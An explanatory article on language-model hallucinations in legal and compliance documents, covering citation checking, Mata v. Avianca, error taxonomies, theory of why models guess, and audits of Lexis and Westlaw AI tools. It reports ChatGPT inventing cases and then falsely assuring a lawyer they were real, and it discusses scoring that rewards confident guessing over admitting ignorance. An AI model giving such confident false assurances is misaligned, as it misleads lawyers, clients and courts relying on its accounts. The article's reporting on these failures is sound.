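# Language-model errors in legal and regulatory compliance work

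## How legal and compliance documents rely on citations, and what can go wrong in them

Lawyers, companies and public bodies use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to draft documents that tell other people what the law requires. These drafts usually read well and format their references correctly. But some cite court decisions that don't exist or real decisions about something else, and some leave out a rule that the document needed. "Hallucination" is the common name for false content that a language model presents as fact. Courts have encountered hallucinations often since 2023. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 affected court matters.

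The harm an error does depends on who acts on the document. A brief, which is a party's written argument to a court, goes to a judge who will rule partly on the strength of it. It also goes to the other side's lawyers, who are paid to attack it. An advice letter goes to a client who may sign a contract or drop a claim because of it, and who often has neither the training nor the database subscription to check it. A compliance procedure is a set of internal instructions for satisfying a regulation. An organisation's employees follow its steps, mostly without seeing the law behind them. An auditor or regulator may read the procedure only much later and, like the advice letter, it has no opponent looking for faults.

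### Why readers trust references they have not opened

Legal writers support nearly every statement with an authority, which is a source of law such as a statute, regulation or court decision. They cite so many authorities that readers could not get through the text if they followed each one. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, a study of false citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected federal appellate briefs, the longest of which had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. In *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, Martin (2013) tells students that with experience they will learn to follow an argument without being interrupted by the references in it, and admits that citations are a bother until the reader wants to use one.

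That habit was fairly safe when writing a citation usually meant finding the decision. A lawyer normally got the volume and page number from the case or from someone else's reference to it. The Claremont Colleges Library lists showing that the analysis is the result of careful research as one purpose of legal citation, and for most of the history of legal writing, readers could reasonably infer that research from a citation. Made-up citations did occur before language models, but Liu and colleagues describe them as rare. A language model can produce the form of a citation without anyone having done the research, so the form is now much weaker evidence that a person has read the source.

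### The parts of a case citation

According to the Bluebook, the dominant American citation manual, a citation's central function is to let the reader find the source efficiently. Liu and colleagues break down the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The middle part, "997 F.2d 762, 767", refers to a reporter, which is a numbered series of volumes in which a publisher collects decisions.

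| Part | In the example | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Aves v. Shah* | Whether the decision found at that place is between these parties |
| Volume | 997 | Whether the series has such a volume, and which book or file to open |
| Reporter | F.2d (Federal Reporter, Second Series) | Whether this series prints decisions of the court named |
| First page | 762 | Whether a decision begins there |
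| Pincite | 767 | Whether that page holds the quoted words or supports the statement |
| Court | 10th Cir. (the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit) | Whether the decision binds the court that is reading, or only persuades |
| Year | 1993 | How old the decision is, and whether later law may have overtaken it |

Some parts of a citation overlap, so a reader can catch some mistakes without looking up the source. *The Indigo Book* (Sprigman and Romig, 2023), a free citation manual, lists the Federal Reporter's Fourth Series as the place for federal appellate decisions from July 2021 onward. A citation that pairs a 2022 date with "F.2d", the Second Series, is therefore wrong. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a citation is correct, because a false citation can also have a matching date and series.

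A writer who cites a decision must also note if a higher court later reversed it. Martin points out that leaving out this history amounts to claiming that there is nothing to report. To check that claim, a reader needs a citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite that shows how later courts have treated a decision.

Citations to statutes and regulations show where to find the text. For example, 11 U.S.C. § 362(a) refers to title 11 of the United States Code, section 362, subsection (a), under which a bankruptcy filing automatically halts other proceedings against the debtor. That rule was at the centre of the case that made false citations widely known.

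### *Mata v. Avianca*

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls the lawsuit the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief. Castel (2023), the federal judge who heard the case, described the events in detail in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

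Avianca asked the court in January 2023 to dismiss Mata's claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel with a two-year limit. Mata's lawyers wanted case law to support their argument that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses that limit. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and the reply contained no case law. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings (a holding is what a court actually decided on a point of law) and for more cases. ChatGPT responded with cases it had invented, including excerpts.

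Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so on March 1 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document. LoDuca had known Schwartz for more than twenty-five years. He read the text for flow and grammar but did not open any of the authorities it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. Neither of Mata's lawyers withdrew anything. The court also searched for the cases without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. On April 25 he filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and attached what purported to be copies or excerpts of all but one.

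The attached opinions contained errors that a careful reader would have noticed. The supposed decision in "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" was attributed to an Eleventh Circuit panel that included a Fifth Circuit judge. It began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then discussed an Anish Varghese who had been denied boarding, and broke off without a conclusion. Another invented opinion, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cited itself as precedent. Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full text of "Varghese" and not found it. Castel thought this search had probably happened before the March filing, though Schwartz's answer could also refer to the April one.

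Schwartz first admitted the source of the cases on May 25, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. He attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. The timing of this exchange is disputed. His May affidavit suggested that he asked before one of the filings, but in June he said he asked after the judge's order of May 4, when he already suspected the cases were fake. The check was worthless in either case because he was using the program that had made up the cases to verify them.

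On June 22 Judge Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry, Schwartz had kept quiet about what he could not find, and both had stood by the cases after others questioned them. He attached the fake "Varghese" decision to his order as an exhibit, and legal databases later recorded a history for it.

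### The kinds of error

There is no settled classification of false citations. UNC Law Library reports that in 2026 the publisher of Lexis was preparing labels for four kinds. Liu and colleagues distinguish five, derived from court filings. Their list is more useful because it separates a wrong page from a wrong quotation. A single citation can have several of these faults.

A fabricated citation refers to an authority that does not exist. In a Nevada case, *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a self-represented ("pro se") litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", but there is no such decision.

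In a mismatched citation, the name and the reference number belong to different cases. Liu and colleagues give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", whose number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reader who checks only that the number belongs to a real decision will miss the error. The same check also misses some fabricated cases. The number that ChatGPT gave for "Varghese" falls inside a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins 48 pages earlier in the same volume and is from the year ChatGPT gave.

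The next kind of error, a wrong pincite, sends the reader to the right decision but the wrong page. Lawyers made this error before language models arrived. Liu and colleagues found an example from that time in a brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, where the lawyers cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for material on page 68. An error of one page is a nuisance, but in a long opinion a pincite that is far off may leave the reader unable to confirm the point at all. At least one federal court, in Ohio, has announced that it will disregard case citations that lack pincites.

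A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the source does not contain. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* as recognising courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words do not appear in the decision, but they sound right because *Chambers* is a real and famous case about the power to sanction.

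The misgrounded citation, which attaches a real, correctly referenced authority to a statement it does not support, is the hardest citation error to see. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for what a plaintiff must prove about the content and origin of defamatory words. The decision contains nothing on that question. Every part of such a reference can be correct, so only a person or program that reads the decision will find the error. Liu and colleagues call this "content misrepresentation" and consider it the kind of error most likely to distort the outcome of a case.

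Those five kinds cover citations to court decisions in briefs. Compliance documents rely mostly on statutes, regulations and official guidance, and they have to be complete, so two more kinds belong on the list.

The first is the garbled citation, which refers to a real source but gets a detail wrong. ChatGPT produced one inside the fake "Varghese" opinion, which cites a real decision, *In re PPI Enterprises*, with the correct name and number but assigns it to the Second Circuit instead of the Third. (The decision was also irrelevant to the point, so the citation was misgrounded as well.) People make the same kind of error: one of the pre-2022 briefs has "216 F.3d 659" where the writer meant "276 F.3d 659". For legislation, the nearest published category is in *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal tasks, which counts it as a separate error when the statute and article are right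 but the paragraph or item is wrong. In a brief, such an error means the reader has to search for the right passage. In a compliance procedure, it may change which duties a company follows. If one paragraph of a regulation binds manufacturers and the next binds importers, a one-digit error can direct an importer to the manufacturers' duties.

An omission is a requirement, exception or authority that the document needed but the model left out. For example, ChatGPT's first answer to Schwartz was that the question depended on the law of the country where the lawsuit was filed. It cited no cases, and left out the decisions in which, as Castel noted, American courts have generally held that the Convention is meant to set a uniform time limit across its member countries. Lawyers made similar omissions long before ChatGPT existed. In 1993 a New York federal judge admonished an attorney for failing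 to disclose that the only decision he had cited for an argument had been overturned on appeal.

Omission differs from the other six problems because it leaves no reference to look up. A checker can confirm that every citation in a compliance procedure is accurate and still approve a document that lacks a reporting deadline. In litigation, the other side may supply the missing authority, but nobody has that role when a company writes its own procedure, so the gap can remain until an inspection or an accident.

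### How a language model writes, and what retrieval changes

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is finished. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but it still writes one token at a time, and nothing in this procedure requires it to look anything up. If asked for a case on bankruptcy and air travel, it is likely to produce two party names, a volume number, "F.3d", a page, a court and a year, because legal texts contain a great many citations in that pattern. The most likely continuation is often correct for a famous case, because the training text repeats its citation so many times,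 but the model can complete the pattern just as fluently for a case that is obscure or does not exist.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the writing. The system turns the user's question into a query, runs it against a collection such as a database of decisions or a company's file of regulations, and selects the passages that match best. The model then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer from them, usually with links. This makes the model less likely to invent a case and gives the reader sources to check. But the model still writes by prediction, so it can misreport a text it has just been given. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes such errors in legal work, including misstating a holding and crediting a legal standard to the wrong authority. The search can also return a decision that a later court has overruled, or one that shares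 the question's vocabulary but concerns a different rule. If the search misses an important passage, the model writes from what it has, and the answer often gives no sign that a requirement is missing.

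## Drafting with a language model and how false citations arise

People who draft legal documents with a language model may ask it to find a case that supports an argument, work from a regulation they provide, condense a long decision, or correctly format a list of sources they paste in. The model can introduce an error in any of these tasks, including formatting, where the writer already has the right source.

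### Answering from memory

A model with no search tool or supplied document writes about cases from patterns it learned in training, and the result is often partly right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of them searched the web. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. All three chatbots gave wrong titles that sounded like computer science. GPT-4o named the right university but gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave MIT and 2007.

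Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such answers to the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. The paper proves that a model fitted in this way should be expected to produce false statements even if the training text contains none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is true. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random, plausible false ones and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the sorting goes badly, the model must be giving real weight to false statements, and so it will sometimes write them. The result is an inequality:

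share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of misjudged statements − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements the model could make and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Both corrections are small for the facts that matter here. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that misjudges 10% of such statements will therefore write false ones roughly 20% of the time or more.

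Misjudgement is unavoidable when a fact follows no pattern, as with a stranger's date of birth, which can't be worked out from their name. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a minimum error rate for such facts, and the later paper extends it to models that can answer "I don't know". The minimum depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that a sample containing many things seen only once has probably missed many more altogether.

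Kalai and colleagues write about birthdays and dissertations, but case citations have the same weakness. Their form is regular, but their content is mostly arbitrary, because nobody can work out the volume and page from the parties' names. A long series of reports has hundreds of volumes of a thousand pages or more, so there are hundreds of thousands of wrong combinations for each right one. A trial court's ruling on a narrow point may appear in the training text once or not at all, and lawyers usually need help with narrow points.

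### Why a model guesses

A model could still say that it does not know a case. In the second stage of training, post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour, often to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this aim. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a citation would average 0.3 points by giving it and zero by declining, and guessing never lowers the expected score, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false content.

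The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 30% sure then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points if it guesses, so it does better to decline. Legal work resembles this scheme much more than one with no penalty. If the model provides no case, the lawyer loses some time and goes to a database, but a lawyer who files an invented case may lose the confidence of the client and the judge.

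Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the argument's main limit, which is that errors are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate. Commercial chatbots have all been through post-training, which can change how their probabilities relate to the truth. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training but less closely afterwards. Nobody can therefore work out how often ChatGPT will invent a case by counting the rare ones in a training set.

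The argument about scoring also has more logical than empirical support. It shows that developers who train for high scores have an incentive to produce a model that guesses, but it rests on a survey of tests, not on an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and false answers became rarer. It is unclear how much of the guessing in legal drafts comes from this incentive.

### How often ChatGPT has invented citations

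The first widely quoted error rates came from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), in which Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked chatbots questions about federal court cases. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These figures are now of historical interest, since the models are long out of date and the questions did not ask for a draft.

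Asking a model the same question twice is a poor way to verify a holding. In one part of that study, researchers asked models for the main holding of a case and judged the answers by whether two replies from the same model agreed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw. The agreement test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were free of false content.

Liu and colleagues tested drafting more directly. They took real court filings that contained false citations and reconstructed the kind of prompt that might have produced them. In one prompt, the user asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees, lists facts about her income and household, and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which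 had been the default in the free service at the time. The drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 rates (p = 0.001). A new model therefore does not always invent fewer cases than the one before, although even the GPT-5.1 rate is about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate.

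The count covers only fabricated and mismatched citations. It leaves out wrong page numbers, invented quotations and real cases that do not support the statement they are cited for, so the share of citations with some fault was probably higher than these rates, by an unknown amount. The count also leaves out cases and rules that the draft should have mentioned but didn't.

Other features of the experiment also make its results hard to apply to an ordinary office. The prompts came from documents that had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than average. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web while they wrote, and a model that can look up a case may do much better. Stronger models have also been released since GPT-5.1. The 6.57% figure measures one version under one set of conditions, so a firm that uses a different model or a research tool with its own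 database needs figures for that product.

Newer GPT models put more citations into each document and chose less familiar cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. An obscure case may suit the facts better than a landmark one, but a reader is less likely to recognise it and may have more trouble finding it.

GPT-4o cited the least familiar cases and also had the lowest error rate, which does not fit well with the idea that rarity causes invention. Part of the explanation may be that an invented case has no later citations to count, so it is left out of the comparison. If GPT-3.5 tried to cite obscure decisions and mostly made them up, mostly well-known cases would remain. Differences in training probably matter too. Rarity may explain which citations a given model gets wrong, but not why one version does better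 than another.

### From the rate per citation to the risk per document

One invented case makes a brief defective, so even a false-citation rate of 1.23% matters. If each citation has an independent probability p of being false, a document with n citations has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one false citation. For ten citations, that chance is about 12% at a rate of 1.23% and 49% at 6.57%.

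| Citations in the document | Chance of at least one false citation at 1.23% | Chance at 6.57% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 29% |
| 10 | 12% | 49% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% |
| 30 | 31% | 87% |

The table also shows that longer lists of citations increase the risk of an error in a document, even if the model's error rate stays constant. At the lower rate, citing twenty cases instead of ten nearly doubles that risk.

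However, the citation errors in a brief are probably not independent. The citations tend to concern the same few legal questions, so a model that has little information about one of them is likely to make repeated errors. A request can also presuppose law that does not exist, and any case the model cites in response must then be invented or misread. The model also bases each sentence on what it has already written, so a false case early in a draft can lead to more. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers listed seven cases cited in a single filing that they could not find, which is consistent with errors that are not independent.

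The number of documents affected depends heavily on whether false citations cluster. At the GPT-5.1 rate, one hundred documents with ten citations each would contain about 66 false citations. These would affect about 49 documents if they occurred independently, but only seven if they were concentrated in as few documents as possible. The true figure for clustered errors lies between the two, and it can't be determined from the experiment's published averages. The 12% and 49% are therefore best read as illustrations of how quickly small rates add up. If errors cluster, a reviewer who finds one false citation in a draft also has a strong reason to distrust the others.

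### Working from supplied text

A model can contradict text that is in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D. A better model can fix this sort of error, but reasoning cannot recover the page number of a case that the model has never seen and cannot look up.

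Lou and Shin review experiments from 2024 in which models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long text and much less well when it was in the middle. This weakness matters in legal work because a statute may set out a duty on one page and the exception many pages later. The experiments used older models and general material, so they help show where to look for errors but are little guide to how often a current model will make one when working with a regulation.

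The supplied text may also lack the answer. In other work that Lou and Shin describe, leading models often answered even when the material was insufficient, and became more confident as they received more material that still did not settle the question. A compliance officer who adds ten loosely related guidance documents to a prompt may thus get a more confident answer that is no better supported. Kalai and colleagues' point about scoring also applies here, since a model that has learned to guess may still do so when a search finds nothing conclusive.

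Summarising adds another risk because a summary leaves things out, and a legal rule often depends on its qualifications. Liu and colleagues created test cases by instructing a model to distort holdings, and these distortions illustrate what can go wrong. The model was told to drop or add a limit, turn a mandatory rule into a discretionary one, reverse who has to prove a point, or move a rule to the wrong stage of a case. In one example, the original sentence states that an appeal court reviews a certain question "de novo" (afresh), while the altered version has the court defer heavily to the trial judge. A lawyer who relied on the altered version would misjudge the client's chances on appeal, even though the citation attached to it would be correct.

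Those distortions were deliberate, so they don't measure how often models produce them by accident. But each one changes only a few words, so it is easy to introduce while shortening a text and hard to notice afterwards. In a compliance document, an omission can cause the damage. Suppose a regulation requires a company to report a fault within ten days, or within two days if someone is injured. Employees who follow a summary that mentions only the ten days will report injuries late.

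### Reformatting references that were correct

A language model can introduce errors into a reference even when the writer has already found the source and only wants the reference formatted. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) lists formatting and proofreading among the tasks in which AI can introduce false information if nobody reviews the result. The model formats a reference by writing it out again, so it predicts any detail that it does not copy exactly or that the user did not supply.

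A copyright case against Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, shows how false citations arise. Concord Music Group and other music publishers had sued over song lyrics, and in spring 2025 the two sides were arguing about how many records of Claude conversations Anthropic should hand over. In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, Chen (2025), an Anthropic data scientist, proposed a random sample of one million. Her calculation used a 25% margin of error, and a footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician* as support.

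The footnote gave the right journal, year, volume, pages and link for a real article by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, whose title begins "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events". But it gave the wrong authors, Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, and the wrong title, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". At a hearing on May 13, the publishers' lawyers told the court that no such article existed and that the two supposed authors had never worked together.

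Two days later, Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, explained the mistake under oath in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025). She said a colleague had found the article through a Google search, and she then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the wrong title and authors, and it introduced wording errors into two other references. It changed the title of a Penn State teaching page from "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation". It also changed the company name Windward Environmental to "Lower Windward Environmental", probably because the title of the company's report begins with "Lower Duwamish Waterway".

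Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the link, but the pattern of errors suggests that it may not have. The article's web address contains the journal's serial number and the year, both of which Claude got right, but does not contain the title or the authors' names. If Claude had only the address, it had to fill in the rest, much as a model does when someone asks for a case from memory. This would not explain the stray "Lower" in the company's name.

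The firm's own check missed all three errors. Its reviewers clicked on the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They did not notice that the article's title differed from the one in the footnote. Whether the source supports the claim is usually the most important thing to check, and the working link may have made the rest of the reference seem correct. To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare every field of the finished citation with the source.

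The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Dukanovic called it an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority. The publishers objected in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that Anthropic was playing down false information in a sworn statement. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen took a position between them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She called the reference "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but gave weight to the fact that a person had found a real article and linked to it correctly. She was still troubled by how a completely changed title could have survived a manual check. She struck the paragraph that relied on the footnote, found that the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, and treated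 that as a factor in her conclusion. She set the margin of error at about 11.3%, between the two sides' proposals, and ordered Anthropic to produce five million records.

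## Choosing a research tool and reading the audits

A lawyer who does not want a model to answer from memory can buy a research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to search a legal database before writing an answer. The two dominant sellers in the United States are LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In early advertising, LexisNexis offered linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Outside researchers have since tested these and similar tools and reported failure rates from 17% to well over half. The rates vary partly because the tools differ and partly because the audits define failure differently.

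### What counts as an error

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, judge an answer by whether it is correct and whether it is grounded. A correct answer addresses the question and contains no factual error. A grounded answer also cites legal documents that support its key statements and apply in the right place and time. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or cites nothing.

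This definition is broader than the ones in the advertising. The LexisNexis promise was true only in the sense that the links opened real documents, and a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible answer that was completely false. A buyer told that a tool does not hallucinate should therefore ask whether that also rules out citing a real case for something it did not decide.

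Audits also differ in how they grade accurate but incomplete answers. Magesh and colleagues count a partly correct answer as correct, so an answer that accurately lists three of a statute's four filing requirements can pass. An auditor who requires all four would fail it. The stricter rule is the relevant one for compliance documents because they have to be complete.

### The first preregistered test of Lexis and Westlaw

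In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and compared them with GPT-4 without a database. Ask Practical Law AI is a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own guides and articles on legal practice. The researchers registered their questions publicly before the tests, so they could not pick questions afterwards to make the tools look bad.

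The researchers pasted 202 questions into the tool's chat window and marked the answers by hand. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice books. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or a later court had overturned a case. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. A separate marker, who had not seen the original marks, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

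| Tool | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval helped. With about 200 questions, chance could move the Lexis figure by about five points either way and the Westlaw figure by six or seven, which is too little to explain the gap between them.

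How an audit treats refusals changes its ranking of the tools. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about as small a share of all questions as Lexis+ AI, but it gave complete answers to only 38% of them. Close to half of those complete answers contained hallucinations, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to include a false statement. Counting errors per statement would probably have narrowed Westlaw's gap with Lexis+ AI, although that may not help a lawyer who has to check 350 words instead of 219.

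Most of the published examples involve real cases, so a reader who only clicked the links to check that the decisions existed would have missed the errors. Lexis+ AI described a California decision on vehicle searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported that under *Robers v. United States* a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

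To trace the errors, Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found useful material but misreported it, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. The researchers inferred these causes without seeing which passages the model received, because the systems are closed.

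They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that carried a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the reader lost the best chance of noticing the problem when the citation was left out. An uncited sentence in an otherwise well-cited answer deserves extra suspicion.

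The tools did better than expected on questions with false premises. When a question relied on an old dispute about the time limit for certain whistleblower claims, Lexis+ AI answered that Congress had since amended the statute, and it cited the current section.

### The vendors' objections and the rerun

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to it, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that it had not built that product for research into statutes and decisions, and that the product was meant to decline questions outside its own material. The objection is fair for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but it does not explain the false ones, and the company did market the underlying collection for general legal research.

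LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) raised another fair objection. The study's first version quoted the "nearly zero" claim against Thomson Reuters, but the executive was describing the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. LexisNexis promoted the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which advertised that its product gave accurate answers more than three times as often as its competitor's product.

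Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. The company says it did so in the days before publication, while Magesh and colleagues say it was after the first release. The researchers ran the questions between May 23 and 27, and the result was worse for Thomson Reuters than the original result. LawNext reported that Westlaw's tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

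Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). That figure and the study's 42% could both be right. Dahn's tests reflected how customers used the product, while Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. They also counted an answer as accurate only if it was grounded. But buyers can't check the 90% figure without the questions and marking rules, so it is of little use to them.

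Thomson Reuters had also argued, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that researchers should set benchmarks and definitions together with the industry. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, does something close to this by getting each vendor's approval before testing and letting vendors withdraw before publication. Its October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research covers three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. All answered about 200 questions from law firms, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

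The AI products scored between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their shorter answers left out elements the markers were looking for, though fewer of their answers scored zero. The specialist tools averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on sources. That result can help a firm decide whether to pay for a legal database, but not whether to choose Westlaw or Lexis, because neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted in. A third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI's earlier report, published in February 2025, had no legal research results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025).

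### Surveys of the law in fifty states

Companies that operate across the United States often need to know which states have a particular rule. The US Department of Labor surveys state unemployment insurance law every year, which takes teams of its attorneys more than six months. LexisNexis and Westlaw promise that their AI tools can produce a fifty-state survey within minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both companies' tools against the Department's survey, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state law, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp overpayments from a person's unemployment benefits.

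They also tested STARA, a research tool that splits a state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references each one depends on. It then has a language model judge whether each provision answers the question. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the tool found. A false positive is a "yes" where the answer key has "no".

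| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% | not reported |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 596 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 97 |
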